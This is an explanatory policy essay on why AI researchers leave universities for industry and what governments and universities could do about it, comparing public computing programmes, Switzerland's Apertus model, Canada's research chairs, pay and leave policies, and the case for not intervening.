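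Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the frontier labs use in H100 equivalents, a unit that converts each type of chip according to how many calculations it can do per second. The table counts each British chip as one H100 and each of the 4,000 newer Nvidia chips in Horizon, the NSF's new supercomputer in Texas, as two and a half.

| Computing resource | Date | H100 equivalents | Share of OpenAI's |
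|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 100% |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | 1,190,000 | 68% |
| Horizon | July 2026 | about 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Britain's two clusters | April 2026 | about 6,500 | 0.4% |
| Initial NAIRR pilot | 2024 | about 5,000 | 0.3% |

The estimate for OpenAI could be off by several hundred thousand in either direction. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers. The public machines are twice as large relative to the half used for research and training as they are relative to the total, but they are still tiny by comparison.

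The gap has also widened quickly. When the NAIRR pilot began, its 5,000 chips equalled about 5% of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's capacity then grew about 17-fold in two years. The British government plans to expand its resource at least twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion, according to its science department, DSIT (2026). A twentyfold increase from the two clusters in the table would give about 130,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of what OpenAI had in 2025.

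### Who gets the chips, and how soon

A few hundred chips for a month would be enough for many experiments on how models learn, so researchers can do useful work without matching OpenAI's computing power. Whether a public programme can offer that depends on how it divides its machines. AI researchers would share Horizon, a supercomputer that cost more than $400 million, with other scientists who have as good a claim to it. The Texas Advanced Computing Center's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) lists astronomers, earthquake modellers and particle physicists among the machine's early users.

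Slow allocation of computing time is another problem. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the operators of British research computers and reports that some took months to decide who would get time. One service assessed about 67 applications per round, judging the science and the computing needs separately. A researcher at a company may have to argue with a manager for chips, but can probably try an idea and abandon it in less time than these decisions take.

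Nobody knows how much research the public machines produce, either. Zachariadis and colleagues found that operators recorded how much capacity users reserved, rather than how much useful work they did with it. *After the Award* (2026) raises a similar concern about programmes that give academics access to advanced models. Administrators may count an award as access even if the recipient can't activate it or isn't allowed to use it with the relevant data. Frontier labs ran six of the ten programmes it examined, so some of this access depends on the companies universities are trying to compete with.

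Public programmes are also meant to help researchers at poorer universities, and this purpose can conflict with retention. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about three-quarters of the time used on national research computers from 2014 to 2023. They see this as unfair. But frontier labs recruit heavily from those same universities, so a programme designed only for retention might concentrate its chips there even more.

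The American programme also depends on the NSF, whose budget is uncertain. Professors deciding whether to turn down a company's offer need to know that they will still have access to the chips in three years. For 2027 President Trump asked Congress for $4 billion for the agency, less than half the $8.75 billion it had received the year before. In April a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026).

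### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland put a large share of its public computing into building one language model, Apertus, released in September 2025. Researchers at its two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, built it with the national supercomputing centre. They published its weights, code, training data and methods, which few companies do. They also respected restrictions on data use and included many languages that commercial developers neglect.

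The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations needed to train a model at six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴ for this model. That is roughly a third of the usual estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. So a public project could train a model at nearly the scale of the frontier two and a half years earlier, but it had no prospect of catching up.

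The Swiss team that trained Apertus used up to 4,096 chips at once. The NAIRR pilot had about the same number but spread them over hundreds of projects, and a 1/900 share was too small for any American professor to train a similar model. The Swiss approach is much better for researchers who want to build large models, but it leaves fewer chips for everyone else. The project needed a grant of only about 20 million Swiss francs, largely because the supercomputer already existed.

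Apertus shows that universities can still do this kind of work, but there are no published figures on whether it kept anyone in a university. Sanmi Koyejo's group at Stanford had produced one of the models in Marin, the open American project, and he still went to Meta. He also had a start-up to sell, so a larger public model might have made no difference to him.

### Canada's chairs

Canada has tried to retain researchers directly. In 2017 the federal government gave CIFAR, a research organisation, C$125 million for a national AI strategy, which included chairs for leading researchers at institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Each chair provides at least five years of research funding and support for students. The chairs are meant for people who might leave because they are tired of applying for grants, or because another country has offered them more.

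The 2021 federal budget added C$162.2 million over ten years to attract and retain academic talent. If all of it went to about 120 chairs, each would receive around C$135,000 a year. That would pay for two or three doctoral students but not much computing power, and it would be far below a frontier lab's salary.

The programme also lets chairholders work for companies. Joelle Pineau of McGill University held a chair while she helped lead Meta's AI research, and her colleague Doina Precup held one while running Google DeepMind's Montreal office. Both remained professors in Canada, at least part-time, and their laboratories brought jobs to Montreal. Someone who thinks dual appointments weaken universities would count both cases as failures.

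CIFAR's 2020 assessment of the strategy described the researchers recruited through it and the growth of Canada's AI sector. But many of those researchers might have come or stayed anyway, and AI was growing nearly everywhere. No published evaluation appears to compare the departure rates of chairholders and similar professors without chairs. The chairs may well have worked, particularly in attracting people from abroad, but the evidence for them is still mostly the number of appointments.

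### Why Sanders and Schneier reject a pay contest

Sanders and Schneier argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that universities should not try to match company salaries, even if wealthy donors would pay. They think the companies are paying for a myth, the "10x engineer" who achieves ten times as much as a colleague. In their view, strong institutions achieve more than stars, last longer than any one career, and spread decisions among committees and reviewers instead of leaving them to one person.

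They cite three studies for their claim that teams matter more. One found that, among papers from 1900 to 2011, those by larger teams had more impact, even excluding self-citations. Another found that the most highly cited scientists tend to have their greatest successes on papers with many authors. The third found that Nobel laureates' teams have grown over time, as have other scientists'.

These studies show that important research increasingly takes many people, but who those people are may still matter, because a star may be the reason a strong team formed. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2010) tested this more directly by studying the effects of eminent life scientists' unexpected deaths. The scientists' collaborators produced 5% to 8% less work, adjusted for quality, and their output did not recover. That is a real loss, though far smaller than the myth of the 10x engineer would suggest.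 Smaller teams can also have an advantage. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) found that they were more likely to produce work that disrupted a field, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas.

Sanders and Schneier make three recommendations. Universities should commit to research in the public interest, with Apertus as the model. They should strengthen networks of researchers at every level and make pay more equal by raising it for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and limiting its growth for prominent professors. They should also offer rewards that companies can't, including intellectual freedom, protection from political and corporate pressure, and promotion for work such as advising governments or maintaining free software.

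Only the first recommendation offers much to a researcher who leaves to get compute, and only if the public project is as large as Apertus and the researcher wants to work on it. Joining a national project also means giving up some of the freedom to choose topics that a university is supposed to offer. Paying students and giving credit for public service do not relieve a shortage of chips, and would probably not sway Joey Gonzalez, the Berkeley professor who said that a company's research resources would be hard to give up.

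The recommendations suit other researchers better. Higher stipends might keep some doctoral students, and researchers under 40 are much more likely to leave than older ones. Protection from corporate pressure should appeal to economists who want to publish findings about AI and jobs that companies may dislike.

Sanders and Schneier also cite evidence that companies that let researchers publish can hire them for about 20% less than companies that don't. In 2021, however, the pay threshold for the best-paid tenth of AI researchers was 64% lower in universities than in industry. If the freedom to publish is worth 20% of an industry salary, it makes up for less than a third of that difference, and the other attractions of a university would have to make up the rest.

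### Higher pay and stricter leave

Matching industry pay would address the most obvious cause of departures. American universities employed about 12,000 AI researchers in 2020–21. Raising the pay of the top tenth by $331,600 each, the difference between the two thresholds, would cost about $400 million a year. With that money, the government could buy another Horizon every year or give 40,000 doctoral students an extra $10,000 each. Companies could respond by raising their own offers, and professors in other subjects would reasonably object to earning so much less.

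A smaller rise, such as $50,000 rather than a million, could still be enough to keep a professor who is undecided. Universities already make counter-offers of this kind, but mostly in private, so outsiders can't tell how often they succeed.

Stricter limits on leave cost almost nothing, but they do nothing about pay or compute and work only by making departure riskier. Suppose ten professors with 20 years of their careers left ask for two years' leave. If the university agrees and five return, it loses 110 years of work, 100 from the five who don't return and 10 from the leave of the five who do. If it refuses, it loses 100 years if five stay and 120 if only four do. Refusing therefore helps only if it keeps at least as many people as would have come back, and someone with an offer from a frontier lab may be willing to resign.

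Universities could instead attach conditions to a professor's leave, such as regular meetings with current doctoral students and an early deadline for deciding whether to return. These conditions would protect the students who suffer most from the professor's absence, though they wouldn't keep more professors at universities.

### Universities hiring philosophers of AI

Universities are hiring philosophers as well as losing them. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports that more than a dozen American departments had advertised permanent-track posts in the philosophy of AI by mid-October 2026, including those at Purdue, Georgia Tech and the University of Illinois at Chicago. Joshua Thurow, chair of philosophy at the University of Texas at San Antonio, said he had never seen one area so dominate what departments wanted.

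Technology companies are recruiting the same people. Cameron Buckner, who has held a University of Florida chair in the subject since 2024, told Palmer that they had already hired half his friends in the field and were offering "wheelbarrows full of money". He said most companies listened to their philosophers, though some had occasionally passed over research on the drawbacks of their products.

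Universities can compete for philosophers partly because most philosophers need little computing power. Secure jobs with freedom to choose one's questions are also unusually valuable in philosophy because they are so scarce. Daily Nous' *AI in the Philosophy Job Market* finds that junior posts have made up more than half of the advertised AI jobs since 2015, and that permanent-track posts have outnumbered fixed-term ones in every full year since 2016. Departments seem to be investing for the long term.

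But the hiring may not enlarge philosophy departments. Thurow explained that many struggle to get any post approved, and choose AI because it excites their administrators. A department that hires a philosopher of AI may therefore give up a specialist in ethics or ancient philosophy. Some advertised posts may also go unfilled, and young philosophers who make a name in these jobs will be easier for companies to find.

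### The case for letting people go

Governments could also choose not to intervene in these moves. Researchers are free to choose their employers, and many of them can do more with a company's chips than with those a university could provide. Akcigit and colleagues think the shift to industry may speed up commercialisation but reduce the sharing of knowledge. The public also gains something if a new model helps doctors or programmers a year earlier.

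Departures can also make room for others. In a later study of eminent life scientists who died early, Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that newcomers then published more in the scientists' fields, and that their papers were unusually influential. The comparison is loose, because a professor who joins Anthropic is still active and may still dominate a subject, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a field always suffers when its leaders leave.

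Paying people to stay is also wasteful if most would have stayed anyway. About 3.4% of university AI researchers moved to industry each year by 2021. If universities paid 100 of them an extra $50,000 each and this halved the departures, they would spend $5 million a year to keep 1.7 people, or nearly $3 million for each person kept. Paying only those with outside offers would be much cheaper, but it would encourage everyone else to seek them too.

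The usual economic reply is that companies pay researchers for the value the company can capture, but much of a professor's value goes to other people. Students go on to found companies or teach, and anyone can use a published method. No employer pays for all of these benefits, so too few people may teach and publish if governments leave it to the market. Gofman and Jin found that fewer AI start-up founders graduated after senior professors left, which is some evidence of such a loss.

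This reply justifies paying for teaching and open research, which is different from paying particular people to stay. Other people can still use a public computer or a doctoral stipend after a famous professor leaves for OpenAI, but a retention bonus helps only if it persuades someone to stay who would otherwise have left. Governments that are unsure why researchers leave would therefore risk less by spending on computers and students than on bonuses.
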